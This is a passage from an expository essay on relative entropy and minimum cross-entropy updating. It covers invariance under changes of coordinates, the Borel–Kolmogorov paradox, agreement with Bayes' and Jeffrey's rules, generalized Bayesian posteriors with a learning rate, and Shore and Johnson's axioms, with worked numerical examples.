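Changing units adds the same constant for every distribution. *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation* (2026) gives the case of two coordinates rescaled by factors a and b, which adds log |ab| and can make the entropy negative. That is awkward for a measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't affect which distribution has the most. Going from side to area is worse, because it adds the average of log 2s, which is larger for distributions that favour large squares. This can reverse a ranking:

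| Distribution | Entropy in sides | Entropy in areas |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 0 | 1.079 |
| Uniform in area | −0.019 | 1.099 |

Maximising entropy can give physicists the wrong answer if they choose the wrong coordinates. If you fix the average energy of a gas and maximise the entropy of the Cartesian components of velocity, you get Maxwell's distribution, which experiments support. Dunkel, Talkner and Hänggi, in *Relative entropy, Haar measures and relativistic canonical velocity distributions*, repeat the calculation with speed and two angles as the coordinates. The result lacks a factor of v² sin θ, where v is the speed and θ is one of the angles, so its density of speeds peaks at zero, where Maxwell's vanishes.

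### Why relative entropy does not change

For densities, relative entropy is

D(Q||P) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] dx,

where q and p are the posterior and prior densities. Let u be another coordinate that matches x one to one and varies smoothly with it. A short interval has the same probability in either description, so the density in u is the density in x multiplied by |dx/du|. This factor is called the Jacobian (with several coordinates it is a determinant). It depends on the point, but not on the distribution, so q and p are multiplied by the same number:

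q(x) |dx/du| / (p(x) |dx/du|) = q(x)/p(x).

The logarithm therefore has the same value at each point in both coordinate systems. Its weight, q(x) dx, is also the same, because it is the probability of a small interval, which doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the interval. The two integrals are equal, so changing coordinates leaves the relative entropy of each permitted posterior unchanged, and the same posterior minimizes it.

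Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, derives the continuous formula by dividing the range into small cells. If a cell has width w, its probabilities are about q(x)w and p(x)w, and w cancels in their ratio. Plain entropy has only one probability inside the logarithm, so w doesn't cancel and a term in log w remains. Differential entropy drops that term, which makes it depend on the choice of coordinates, because cells of equal width in side length have unequal widths in area.

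For the same reason, changing coordinates can change the odds between two points but not the odds factor. If the density is uniform in a square's side length, the densities at sides 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1 to 1. In terms of area, the densities for the same two squares are in the ratio 2 to 1. An update multiplies both ratios by the same number, because q/p at each point doesn't depend on the coordinates.

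*Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014) states the principle that "the system of coordinates carries no information". This requires that someone who had started with areas would have ranked the posteriors in the same order, which is a stronger condition than being able to change variables correctly halfway through a calculation. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, make this an axiom, but the axiom does not determine which function of the ratio q/p to use. Many other divergences are just as invariant, so choosing relative entropy takes further argument. For instance, on the die with an average of 4.5, minimising Σ (Q − P)²/P would give a six a probability of 0.310, whereas minimising relative entropy gives 0.347.

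### The same update in both coordinates

Suppose your prior for the square is uniform in side, and new information raises the probability of "side at most 1.5" from 0.5 to 0.8. The constraint concerns only whether the side is above or below 1.5, so the exponential solution multiplies the density by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for sides up to 1.5 and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for longer ones. Because the prior density is 1, these are also the posterior densities.

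In terms of area, the prior density is 1/(2√a), and the constraint is that the area has a probability of 0.8 of being at most 2.25. The prior probability of that event is √2.25 − √1, or 0.5, so the multipliers are again 1.6 and 0.4. The posterior density is 0.8/√a for areas up to 2.25 and 0.2/√a for larger ones.

To compare the two posteriors, take the probability that the side is at most 1.25. In sides it is 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4. In areas the event is "at most 1.5625", and integrating 0.8/√a from 1 to 1.5625 gives 1.6 × (1.25 − 1), which is also 0.4. Maximising plain entropy under the same constraint doesn't give a single answer:

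| | Working in sides | Working in areas |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy of the posterior from the prior | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Side at most 1.25, by minimum relative entropy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Side at most 1.25, by maximum plain entropy | 0.40 | 0.36 |

### Translating the constraint

The two calculations agree only because the constraint was translated along with the densities. An event is easy to translate, but mistakes are more likely with an average. Under a prior uniform in side, the average side is 1.5, so if someone reports that average, the prior already satisfies the constraint and the rule leaves it unchanged.

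"The average area is 2.25" is a different report from "the average side is 1.5", even though a square with a side of 1.5 has an area of 2.25, because the average of a squared quantity is greater than the square of its average whenever the quantity varies. The prior's average area is 7/3, or about 2.33. To lower it to 2.25, the rule must shift probability toward smaller squares, which raises the probability that the side is at most 1.5 from 0.5 to about 0.54.

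The correct translation of the first report is that the average of √a is 1.5. Dunkel and colleagues handle their energy constraint in the same way. They rewrite energy as a function of the new coordinates, so that each physical state keeps its energy. The solution in the new coordinates is then the old solution multiplied by the Jacobian, as it should be. If a report mentions only "the average square", no choice of divergence can determine which average was meant.

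### The prior is still a choice

As with the die, maximising entropy here is equivalent to minimising relative entropy from a uniform prior. A person who maximises entropy over side lengths implicitly assumes a prior uniform in side length, while a person who works in areas assumes a different prior. Invariance ensures that two people with the same prior and the same information will agree whatever coordinates they use, but it doesn't determine which prior they should have.

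Jaynes tried to settle that with a separate invariance condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a consistency requirement that you assign the same probabilities in two problems if your knowledge is the same in both. For the square, you might treat every power of the side alike. A density proportional to 1/s does this, because it is uniform in log s, and the logarithm of any power of s is a multiple of log s. It gives a probability of about 0.585 that the side is at most 1.5, whether you work in sides or areas. But you need a reason to choose powers over some other family of transformations.

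Dunkel and colleagues show that the choice of symmetry matters in relativistic physics. For a gas of very fast particles, a reference distribution that is unchanged by adding a constant to every momentum leads to the standard formula, the Jüttner distribution. If the reference is instead unchanged by the Lorentz transformations of special relativity, the formula gains an extra factor of one over the energy. The two calculations give different distributions for the gas even though both are invariant under a change of coordinates.

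Some sets have no natural reference. In the usual modern version of a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1888, the task is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Three ways of spreading chords evenly give 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, argue that maximum entropy can't choose between such answers. A measure of size for sets of chords has to be borrowed from some other set, such as the points inside the circle, and infinitely many of the resulting distributions have unbounded entropy and so tie for the maximum. If these distributions give different probabilities for long chords, the paradox remains. If they all give the same probability, a symmetry argument shows that it must be 1/2. But the same argument also gives 1/2 to chords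 less than half as long as the triangle's side and 1/2 to those in between, so three mutually exclusive classes would have a total probability of 1.5, which is impossible.

That is a serious objection to using entropy to produce a distribution from ignorance, but a much weaker one to updating, because anyone who already has a prior over chords can revise it in any coordinates.

The choice of prior is just as unsettled when there are finitely many possibilities. Williams's example contrasts sequences with proportions. For three tosses of a coin that may be biased, you could give each of the eight sequences a probability of 1/8, or you could give each possible number of heads (0, 1, 2 or 3) a probability of 1/4 and divide it equally among the sequences with that number. If you then learn that the expected number of heads is 2, the rule gives three heads a probability of 8/27 (about 0.30) under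 the first prior and about 0.42 under the second.

The two priors represent different beliefs about coins, and relative entropy does not help choose between them. If all sequences are equally likely, the tosses are independent, so seeing heads on the first toss leaves the probability of heads on the second at 1/2. If all proportions of heads are equally likely, that probability rises to 2/3. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap favoured the analogue of the second prior in his inductive logic, partly because it allows learning from experience.

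### Evidence with a prior probability of zero

Suppose you learn that the square's side is exactly 1.5. Any density gives a single point probability zero. If you had learned only that the side was within an interval of width w, the relative entropy of your posterior with respect to a prior uniform in side would be log(1/w). This is 2.3 for a width of 0.1 and 6.9 for a width of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks. At the exact value the relative entropy is infinite, so there is no finite value to minimise.

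With one quantity this hardly matters, because learning its exact value leaves nothing uncertain, but it does matter when the evidence leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the two sides of a rectangle are independent, each with a uniform density from 1 to 2, and you learn that the rectangle is a square. How probable is it that the side is at most 1.5?

You could approach the answer through rectangles that are nearly square. If "nearly" means that the sides differ by less than 0.01, the leeway is the same at every size, and the probability tends to 0.5 as the tolerance shrinks. If it means that the sides differ by less than 1%, a side of 2 gets twice as much leeway as a side of 1, so large squares count for more and the probability tends to 1.25/3, or about 0.417. For any positive tolerance these are different events, and conditioning on each gives an answer that doesn't depend on the coordinates.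 Both sequences of events shrink to the same set of squares, but the conditional probabilities tend to different limits.

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) illustrates it with two independent, normally distributed quantities that turn out to be equal. If you condition on their difference being 0, the most likely common value is 0, but if you condition on their ratio being 1, the density at 0 is zero. In the classic version, an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the surface of a globe, and you learn which meridian it is on. The probability that it lies within 30° of the equator is 1/3 if you approach the meridian through strips of constant width, and 1/2 if you approach it through wedges between neighbouring lines of longitude, which are widest at the equator.

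Andrei Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probability makes no sense for an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Émile Borel had given a more substantial explanation. Borel wanted the measurement described realistically enough to show which events of positive probability the idealised measurement stands for. For the rectangle, that means asking whether the instrument's error is a fixed length or a fixed percentage.

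Bayesian statisticians routinely condition on exact values without trouble. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, a reply to a 2024 preprint which argued that Bayes' theorem breaks down for continuous quantities. Statisticians first choose a variable to condition on, such as a waiting time, and then insert the value they observed. The choice of variable defines a family of posteriors, one for each possible value, which must together reproduce the joint distribution. Rescaling the variable does not change the answer, so conditioning on the ratio of the rectangle's sides is equivalent to conditioning on the logarithm of that ratio. Conditioning on the difference between the sides can give a different result, because the difference is a different variable with its own family of posteriors.

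Minimum cross-entropy updating needs the same care. Caticha derives Bayes' rule by requiring the posterior to put all its probability on the observed value of a measurement. If the measurement is continuous, every such posterior has infinite relative entropy, so the derivation only makes sense as a limit. You require the measurement to fall in a short interval, update, and let the interval shrink. The choice of measurement determines which intervals to use.

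Sometimes there is no named variable, only a report that the rectangle is a square. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, point out that almost any distribution can then serve as the conditional one, and propose a standard choice based on the geometry of the space. Trésor and Lukashchuk also use geometry, but through relative entropy. They add a metric, which gives the distance between any two possibilities, and set an upper bound on the average squared distance from the evidence set, capping large distances for technical reasons. For each positive bound, the rule has a unique solution, which multiplies the prior density by exp(−c × distance²) for some constant c. Under suitable conditions, these solutions approach a single posterior on the evidence set as the bound goes to zero. Ordinary distance in the plane gives 0.5 for the rectangle.

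The answer now depends on the metric, and it stays the same under a change of coordinates only if you transform the metric too. Trésor and Lukashchuk accept this and treat the metric as part of the model. In a simulation, they inferred the pitch of a rotating body from noisy readings when its heading was known. They compared an instrument whose error is an angle in space, such as a camera, with one whose error is a difference in the heading reading, such as an encoder on a vertical axis. Across 2,000 trials at each noise level, 90% intervals for the pitch had the right coverage when the analyst's metric matched the instrument's. With the wrong metric, coverage could be off, and the disagreement between the two analyses grew with the noise.

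Real data rarely come with a known metric. Trésor and Lukashchuk also tried their method on the magnetic directions recorded in ancient rocks, where geologists dispute how the measurements scatter. Metrics that account for the curvature of the sphere predicted held-out measurements slightly better than a flat metric at 7 of 11 sites, which is too few to settle the dispute.

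## When does the rule agree with conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and Bayes' rule?

Minimum cross-entropy updating gives the same answer as conditioning and Bayes' rule when you learn that an event occurred, and the same answer as Jeffrey's rule when you learn new probabilities for the cells of a partition. Three short derivations show this, each by dividing the relative entropy into a part that the information fixes and a part that you can still reduce.

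### Learning that an event occurred

Suppose you learn that E is true. The constraint is Q(E) = 1, so only possibilities inside E contribute to the relative entropy. For those, P(x) = P(E) × P(x given E), and substituting this into the definition gives

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x given E)] − log P(E),

where the sum runs over E. The last term is the same for every permitted Q. The sum is the relative entropy of Q from the old distribution conditioned on E, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if Q(x) = P(x given E) throughout E. The rule therefore reproduces conditioning whenever P(E) is positive, and the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old one is −log P(E).

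In the earlier example with a fair and a loaded die, the probability of a six was 3/12. Conditioning on a six gives "loaded" a probability of 2/3, with a relative entropy of log 4, or 1.386. If you gave each die a probability of 1/2 after seeing the six, the relative entropy would be 1.445. The extra 0.059 comes from changing the odds between "loaded with a six" and "fair with a six" from 2 to 1 to even, a change the evidence doesn't require.

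### New probabilities for a partition

For Jeffrey's rule, the information gives each cell Eᵢ of a partition a new probability Q(Eᵢ). Any possibility x in that cell has Q(x) = Q(Eᵢ) × Q(x given Eᵢ), and P(x) factors in the same way. The logarithm turns these products into sums, so

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(Eᵢ) log [Q(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ)] + Σ Q(Eᵢ) Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the relative entropy of the new proportions within cell i from the old ones. The information fixes every number in the first sum. In the second, you can make each Dᵢ zero without affecting the others, by leaving the proportions in that cell alone. The result is Jeffrey's rule.

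W. A. Whitworth's textbook *Choice and Chance* has a problem of this kind, which predates Jeffrey's rule by decades. Three horses have chances of 2/11, 4/11 and 5/11 of winning a race. News in favour of the first horse raises its chance to 1/2. What are the chances of the other two now?

The partition is "the first horse wins" and "the first horse loses". The probability that the first horse loses falls from 9/11 to 1/2, a factor of 11/18. Multiplying the other two horses' probabilities by this factor gives 4/18 and 5/18, so the odds between them are still 4 to 5.

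| | First horse | Second horse | Third horse | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2/11 | 4/11 | 5/11 | 0 |
| Proportions kept | 1/2 | 4/18 | 5/18 | 0.260 |
| Second horse loses all the probability | 1/2 | 1/22 | 5/11 | 0.411 |

In the last row, the first horse also has a chance of 1/2, but the whole increase comes from the second horse, which changes the odds between the second and third horses from 4:5 to 1:10.

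Jeffrey treats rigidity as a judgement, but here it follows from minimising cross-entropy, because the constraint involves only the cells. If the first horse's chance rose because you saw the second one limping, the constraint must also include the limp, or the rule will still give the second horse a chance of 4/18.

### Observing data

Bayes' rule connects data to hypotheses, and the two may belong to different sets of possibilities. Kostecki (2014), in *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections*, credits Williams with the first derivation of conditioning and Jeffrey's rule from relative entropy, but considers its validity restricted because it doesn't deal with conditional probabilities such as likelihoods. Van Fraassen had suggested remedying this by treating the space of hypotheses and the space of observations as parts of one larger space. Caticha and Giffin use such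 a space to derive Bayes' rule.

They start from a joint prior, which gives a probability to every pair of a hypothesis and a possible observation. Suppose a patient has a 0.2 chance of an infection, and a test is positive for 90% of infected people and 30% of uninfected people. The joint prior is:

| Prior | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Not infected | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
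| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |

The test comes back positive. The constraint is now that the "positive" column has a total of 1 and the "negative" column has a total of 0. It says nothing directly about the rows. With one constraint for each possible observation, the exponential solution multiplies every cell in a column by the same factor. The factor is 1/0.42 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so the posterior is:

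| Posterior | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 3/7 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Not infected | 4/7 | 0 | 4/7 |

The probability of infection is therefore 0.18/0.42, or 3/7. You get the same answer by multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives odds of 3 to 4.

Caticha and Giffin extend the argument to uncertain data by requiring different column totals. Suppose the line on the test strip is faint, and you are only 80% sure that it is positive. The factors become 0.8/0.42 and 0.2/0.58, and the probability of infection is 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 × 0.02/0.58, or about 0.35. This is Jeffrey's rule again, with the possible test results as the partition.

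Kostecki calls fixing the data exactly a "very strong constraint" and regards Jeffrey's rule as the result of weakening it. Later updates can't undo an exact constraint, because a possibility with zero probability stays at zero, but they can move an average away from the value an earlier constraint gave it.

The derivation takes the likelihoods as given. The joint prior already contained 0.9 and 0.3, and minimising relative entropy only preserved the proportions they had produced. If you had started with only the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the two hypotheses, the report "the test was positive" would not have constrained them, and the rule could not have used it. Anyone who can use this derivation can therefore also use Bayes' rule directly.

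### The posterior as a compromise

There is a different connection between relative entropy and Bayes' rule, which uses no constraint on the posterior beyond its being a probability distribution. For each hypothesis θ, take the negative logarithm of the likelihood of the observed data x. This is small if θ made the data probable and large if θ made them improbable. The Bayesian posterior is the distribution Q over hypotheses that minimises

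Σ Q(θ) [−log P(x given θ)] + D(Q||P),

where P(θ) is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

The proof combines the two terms into Σ Q(θ) log [Q(θ) / (P(θ) P(x given θ))]. By Bayes' theorem, P(θ) P(x given θ) equals P(x) P(θ given x), so the sum is the relative entropy of Q from the Bayesian posterior, minus log P(x). As in the first derivation, only the relative entropy depends on Q, and it is zero when Q is the posterior.

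For the positive test, the balance works out as follows (totals may differ in the last digit because of rounding):

| Probability of infection | Average negative log-likelihood | Relative entropy from prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no change) | 0.984 | 0 | 0.984 |
| 3/7 (Bayes' rule) | 0.733 | 0.134 | 0.868 |
| 1 (best fit) | 0.105 | 1.609 | 1.715 |

Without the penalty, the minimum would put all the probability on the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. The lowest total, 0.868, is −log 0.42, which is also the relative entropy of the joint posterior in Caticha and Giffin's derivation. The values match because the joint relative entropy reduces to the sum minimised here once the data are fixed in the joint space. But the two formulations lead to different extensions, because people are tempted to change an expression that has a fit term.

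*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) traces the result to 1975 work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. Statisticians mostly know it from Zellner's *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988). Zellner treated inference as a process whose input is the information in the prior and the likelihood, and whose output is the information in the posterior and in the overall probability of the data. Each kind of information is an average logarithm, weighted by the posterior. The posterior given by Bayes' theorem minimises the output minus the input, and the minimum is zero. Zellner called the theorem 100% efficient because it neither loses nor adds information.

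The journal printed four comments with the article. Jaynes welcomed the result and suggested that a prominent anti-Bayesian, who had dismissed logical consistency as a reason for using Bayes' theorem, might be more impressed by a procedure that wastes no information. Kullback pointed out that Zellner's long proof was unnecessary, because the criterion is a relative entropy and so can't be negative. Bruce Hill asked whether conserving information in this sense is always desirable, since a statistician may reasonably want to revise the model after seeing the data.

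José Bernardo made the most damaging objection. The axioms of information theory lead to logarithms of probabilities, but a likelihood is not a probability distribution over hypotheses. He asked of Zellner's measure, "information about what?" Zellner answered that the measure reflects how spread out the likelihood is, and that the same expression appears in the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior.

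That reply shows that the term is useful in the algebra, but not why a person should minimise this particular combination. Zellner conceded that other combinations are possible. If the prior and the data differ in quality, you could weight them differently, and the solution would no longer be Bayes' theorem. With half weight on the log-likelihood, for example, a positive test would multiply the odds of infection by √3 instead of 3, and the probability would be 0.30 instead of 0.43. The argument therefore needs a reason for the equal weights that give Bayes' theorem.

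### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, take the further step of replacing the negative log-likelihood with any suitable loss function. A loss l(θ, x) measures how badly a value θ fits an observation x. The posterior is then proportional to

P(θ) exp(−w l(θ, x)),

where w is a positive number that sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, this is Bayes' rule.

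Bissiri and colleagues wanted a way to learn about one feature of a population without modelling the whole of it. For example, to learn about the median delay of a train in minutes, counting early arrivals as negative, a standard Bayesian needs a probability for every possible delay under every hypothesis. Their method needs only a loss that the true median minimises on average, such as the absolute difference |θ − x| between a candidate median θ and an observed delay x. Suppose you think the median is 2, 5 or 10 minutes, with equal probability, and you then observe delays of 4, 5 and 12 minutes.

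| Median | Total loss | Posterior if w = 0.1 | Posterior if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.236 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.475 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.288 | 0.007 |

If the longest delay had been 120 minutes instead of 12, every loss would have increased by 108 and the posterior would have been the same. This makes the method attractive when data contain extreme values that no one knows how to model.

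Bissiri and colleagues argue that the exponential form is the only coherent one. Their main condition is that updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating once on the sum of the two losses. They also require, among other things, that the result be the same whether you restrict attention to some of the hypotheses before or after the update, and that adding a constant to every loss not change the result.

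In the proof, the new odds between two hypotheses can depend only on their old odds and the difference in their losses. With three hypotheses, the odds of the first against the third equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. This must hold before and after the update, so the new odds must equal the old odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in loss. When one update follows another, their factors multiply and their losses add. The only factor that fits this pattern and falls as the loss rises is exp(−w × difference in loss).

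The solution has the same form as the one for a constraint on an average, with f equal to minus the loss and k equal to w. The two methods differ in how you find the multiplier. In the train example, w = 0.1 gives a posterior with an average loss of about 11.1. If you had been given that average loss as a constraint, minimum cross-entropy updating would have produced the same probabilities, and the constraint would have determined the multiplier of 0.1. In general Bayesian updating, you aren't given the average, so you have to choose w yourself.

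The choice of w matters a great deal, as the last two columns of the table show. It also depends on the units, since measuring delays in seconds instead of minutes makes every loss 60 times larger. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set w, such as matching the posterior's intervals to conventional confidence intervals, but don't recommend one over the others.

In one of their applications the problem hardly arises. They looked for genetic variants that affect survival among 918 people with colon cancer, using 15,608 markers on one chromosome. A full Bayesian model has to describe how the underlying risk of death changes over time, even if no one is interested in it. They instead used a loss from a standard method in survival analysis, which depends only on the order in which patients died and has a natural weight of 1. The markers with the strongest evidence were broadly the same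 as in a conventional test.

In their other application, they grouped 16 southern US states by Republican vote share from 1900 to 1968, using a loss with no natural scale. Two versions of their calibration gave w = 0.0036 and w = 0.0012. They describe w as quite stable, but tripling w cubes every odds factor, so a factor of 10 becomes 1,000.

### Are the results still beliefs?

Bissiri and colleagues insist that their posterior validly expresses a person's beliefs about θ and is not an approximation to something else. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, disagree. They separate belief posteriors, which come from conditioning in a joint probability model, from decision posteriors, which are weights a person chooses to trade off losses against departures from a default. A loss-based posterior is a belief posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood,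 up to scale and a term that depends only on the data.

The train example passes this test. The total area under exp(−w|x − θ|) over all possible delays is 2/w for every θ. Dividing by that area gives a likelihood called the Laplace distribution. The update is therefore the same as ordinary Bayesian updating, assuming that delays follow this distribution with a known spread.

McAlinn and Takanashi give an example where the rule doesn't agree with Bayes' rule. Suppose you want to learn the spread σ of some measurements y around zero, and you use the loss y²/(2σ²), which is the negative log-likelihood for a normal distribution without the log σ term. Without that term, a larger σ has a smaller loss for every y except 0, so every nonzero observation pushes the posterior towards larger values of σ. No likelihood can do this, because the probabilities of all possible data must add up to 1 for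 each σ, so one value of σ can't make every possible observation more probable than another value does.

The distinction has practical consequences. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1 is also the probability of the data under the model, and the ratio of two such constants measures the evidence for one model over another. For a decision posterior, adding a term that depends only on the data changes the constant but leaves the posterior alone. Two analysts can therefore agree on every posterior probability and still report different evidence for the same pair of models. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data instead. (The cancer study largely escapes this problem, because its ratios compare hypotheses under a single loss and any such term cancels.)

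McAlinn and Takanashi have the stronger argument about what the numbers mean. The coherence theorem shows that the updates are consistent with each other for any fixed w, but it gives no reason to bet on a median of 5 minutes at odds of about 1 to 1 rather than 130 to 1. A likelihood gives a reason because it implies predictions about data, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

Much of the later work therefore concerns w, which statisticians now usually call the learning rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) estimates it from held-out data. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) chooses it by scoring the accuracy and calibration of the resulting causal effect estimates. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies the framework to planning experiments when the assumed model may be wrong,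 and also treats the choice of rate as important.

*Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) states that, when there are several unknown quantities, a single rate can match the posterior's spread to the sampling variation only if two matrices are proportional. One describes how the slope of the loss varies from sample to sample, and the other how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The paper proposes shifting and rescaling the posterior afterwards, which makes the reported uncertainty independent of the rate in large samples.

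Knoblauch and colleagues allow users to replace relative entropy with another divergence and to restrict the posterior to a convenient family of distributions. This can help if the prior is poor or computing power is limited. But the update may no longer multiply prior probabilities by a factor for the data, and with a different divergence, updating in stages generally gives a different result from updating once.

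### How much the agreement proves

The derivations for events, partitions and data show that minimum cross-entropy updating is compatible with Bayesian practice, but they provide less independent support for either than one might hope. Caticha and Giffin call their purpose in relating the two rules "mostly pedagogical", and their case for relative entropy starts from an axiom of locality, which says that if new information doesn't refer to some domain, you need not revise the probabilities conditional on that domain. If you learn only that E is true, you have no new information about which part of E is true. The axiom therefore already leaves the probabilities given E unchanged, as conditioning does, so someone who doubts conditioning has the same reason to doubt the axiom.

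Relative entropy is one of many divergences that Jeffrey's rule minimises. Kostecki cites a theorem of Diaconis and Zabell that Jeffrey's rule minimises every divergence of the form Σ P(x) φ(Q(x)/P(x)) with φ strictly convex. Relative entropy is the case φ(t) = t log t. This is because the new information fixes the average of Q/P within each cell. When φ is strictly convex, the average of φ(Q/P) is smallest if Q/P is constant throughout the cell, which means keeping the old proportions. Carl Wagner has charged that relative entropy's agreement with Jeffrey's rule is a coincidence.

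Some measures fail the test. In Whitworth's race, minimising the plain squared distance Σ (Q − P)² would take the same amount of probability from each of the other two horses, leaving them with 9/44 and 13/44 instead of 4/18 and 5/18. But dividing each squared difference by P(x) gives a divergence in the class, and this divergence gives the same results as relative entropy for the horses, the patient and any event with positive probability. The two differ only where conditioning and Jeffrey's rule give no answer, as with the die's reported average, so we cannot use agreement with conditioning to choose between them there.

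## Do the arguments that single out this rule succeed?

Agreement with Jeffrey's rule cannot single out relative entropy, because by the theorem of Diaconis and Zabell the same rule minimises, for any strictly convex function φ, the sum

Σ P(x) φ(Q(x)/P(x)).

Measures of this form, with φ convex and φ(1) = 0, are called f-divergences. The function φ(t) = −log t gives D(P||Q), which is relative entropy with the distributions swapped. The function (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, Σ (Q − P)²/P, and |t − 1| gives the variation distance, the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

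If φ is strictly convex and φ(0) is finite, minimising the f-divergence also gives conditioning, so the case for relative entropy has to rest on other kinds of evidence or on general principles.

### Where the rivals disagree

A simple example rules out some measures. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and you learn that the third is impossible. Conditioning gives the first two 0.625 and 0.375. Least squares, which minimises Σ (Q − P)² and isn't an f-divergence, divides the spare 0.2 equally and gives 0.6 and 0.4. That changes the odds between them from 5:3 to 3:2, although you learned nothing that favours either. The variation distance doesn't give a unique answer. Its φ consists of two straight lines, so it isn't strictly convex, and the total change is 0.4 however you divide the spare probability.

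The other measures need a harder test. Diaconis and Zabell take a two-by-two table with 1/4 in every cell and require new totals of 1/3 and 2/3 for both the rows and the columns. This is like believing that two coins are fair and independent, then learning that each has a 1/3 chance of heads.

| What you minimise | Both heads | Only first heads | Only second heads | Both tails | Table odds ratio |
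|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1 |
| Variation distance | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 0.56 |
| Chi-squared | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 0.56 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.463 | 1.46 |

Relative entropy keeps the coins independent. Under the variation distance or chi-squared, the second coin has a 1/4 chance of heads if the first lands heads, and a 3/8 chance if it lands tails. Reversed relative entropy links the coins in the opposite direction. You have learned nothing about a link between the coins, so it seems odd to start believing in one. Much of the argument about relative entropy is over whether adopting such a belief is a mistake or just a matter of taste.

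### Shore and Johnson's four axioms

Early defences of maximum entropy relied on entropy's merits as a measure of uncertainty. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1978), the technical report behind their 1980 article, Shore and Johnson thought this left an obvious question unanswered: "why maximize entropy; why not some other function?" They put conditions on the updating procedure instead of on the measure. All four conditions express the idea that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer.

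| Axiom | Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | A prior and a constraint determine one posterior. | Variation distance |
| Invariance | Changing coordinates doesn't change the update. | Plain entropy of a density |
| Subset independence | Updating the probabilities within one subset gives the same result on its own as it does as part of the whole. | Least squares |
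| System independence | With independent priors and separate news about two systems, updating them separately gives the same result as updating them together. | Chi-squared |

The axioms cover priors that give every possibility a positive probability, and constraints that are closed and convex, such as a fixed average or a bound on an average.

Subset independence, like the locality axiom of Caticha and Giffin, requires the proportions within each subset to stay the same when you learn only each subset's total probability. Agreement with Jeffrey's rule follows from this assumption, so it can't count as a further success.

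The proof narrows down the possible measures in stages. Subset independence and the requirement that relabelling the possibilities makes no difference together imply that the measure must be a sum with one term for each possibility, or have its minimum in the same place as such a sum. Full invariance, which an earlier section proved for relative entropy, then forces each term to have the form Q(x) h(Q(x)/P(x)) for some function h. This is an f-divergence with φ(t) = t h(t). Three of the axioms therefore lead back to the family of measures that Jeffrey's rule does not distinguish between, and system independence is needed to single out relative entropy from that family.

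Let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and suppose you learn the average of some quantity a(x). For any smooth f-divergence, the minimum satisfies

φ′(r(x)) = c + k a(x),

where φ′ is the slope of φ, and c and k are constants. Now add a second system with possibilities y and a known average of b(y). The joint minimum satisfies

φ′(r(x, y)) = c′ + k₁ a(x) + k₂ b(y).

System independence requires the joint posterior to be the product of the separate ones, so r(x, y) = r₁(x) r₂(y). The slope φ′ must then turn a product into a sum of one term that depends on x and another that depends on y. Only a logarithm does this, so φ′(t) = A log t + B. Integrating gives φ(t) = A t log t plus terms that have the same value for every posterior, so the rule selects the posterior that minimizes relative entropy. Shore and Johnson then check that relative entropy satisfies all four axioms, because the derivation alone leaves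 open the possibility that no rule does.

System independence is easily confused with additivity, the requirement that the divergence for two independent systems equal the sum of their separate divergences. Shore and Johnson cite a proof by Johnson that additivity allows any weighted sum of D(Q||P) and D(P||Q). The reversed divergence, D(P||Q), is therefore additive, but as the coin example shows, minimizing it with fixed margins doesn't give the independent distribution.

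### Does independence have to survive the update?

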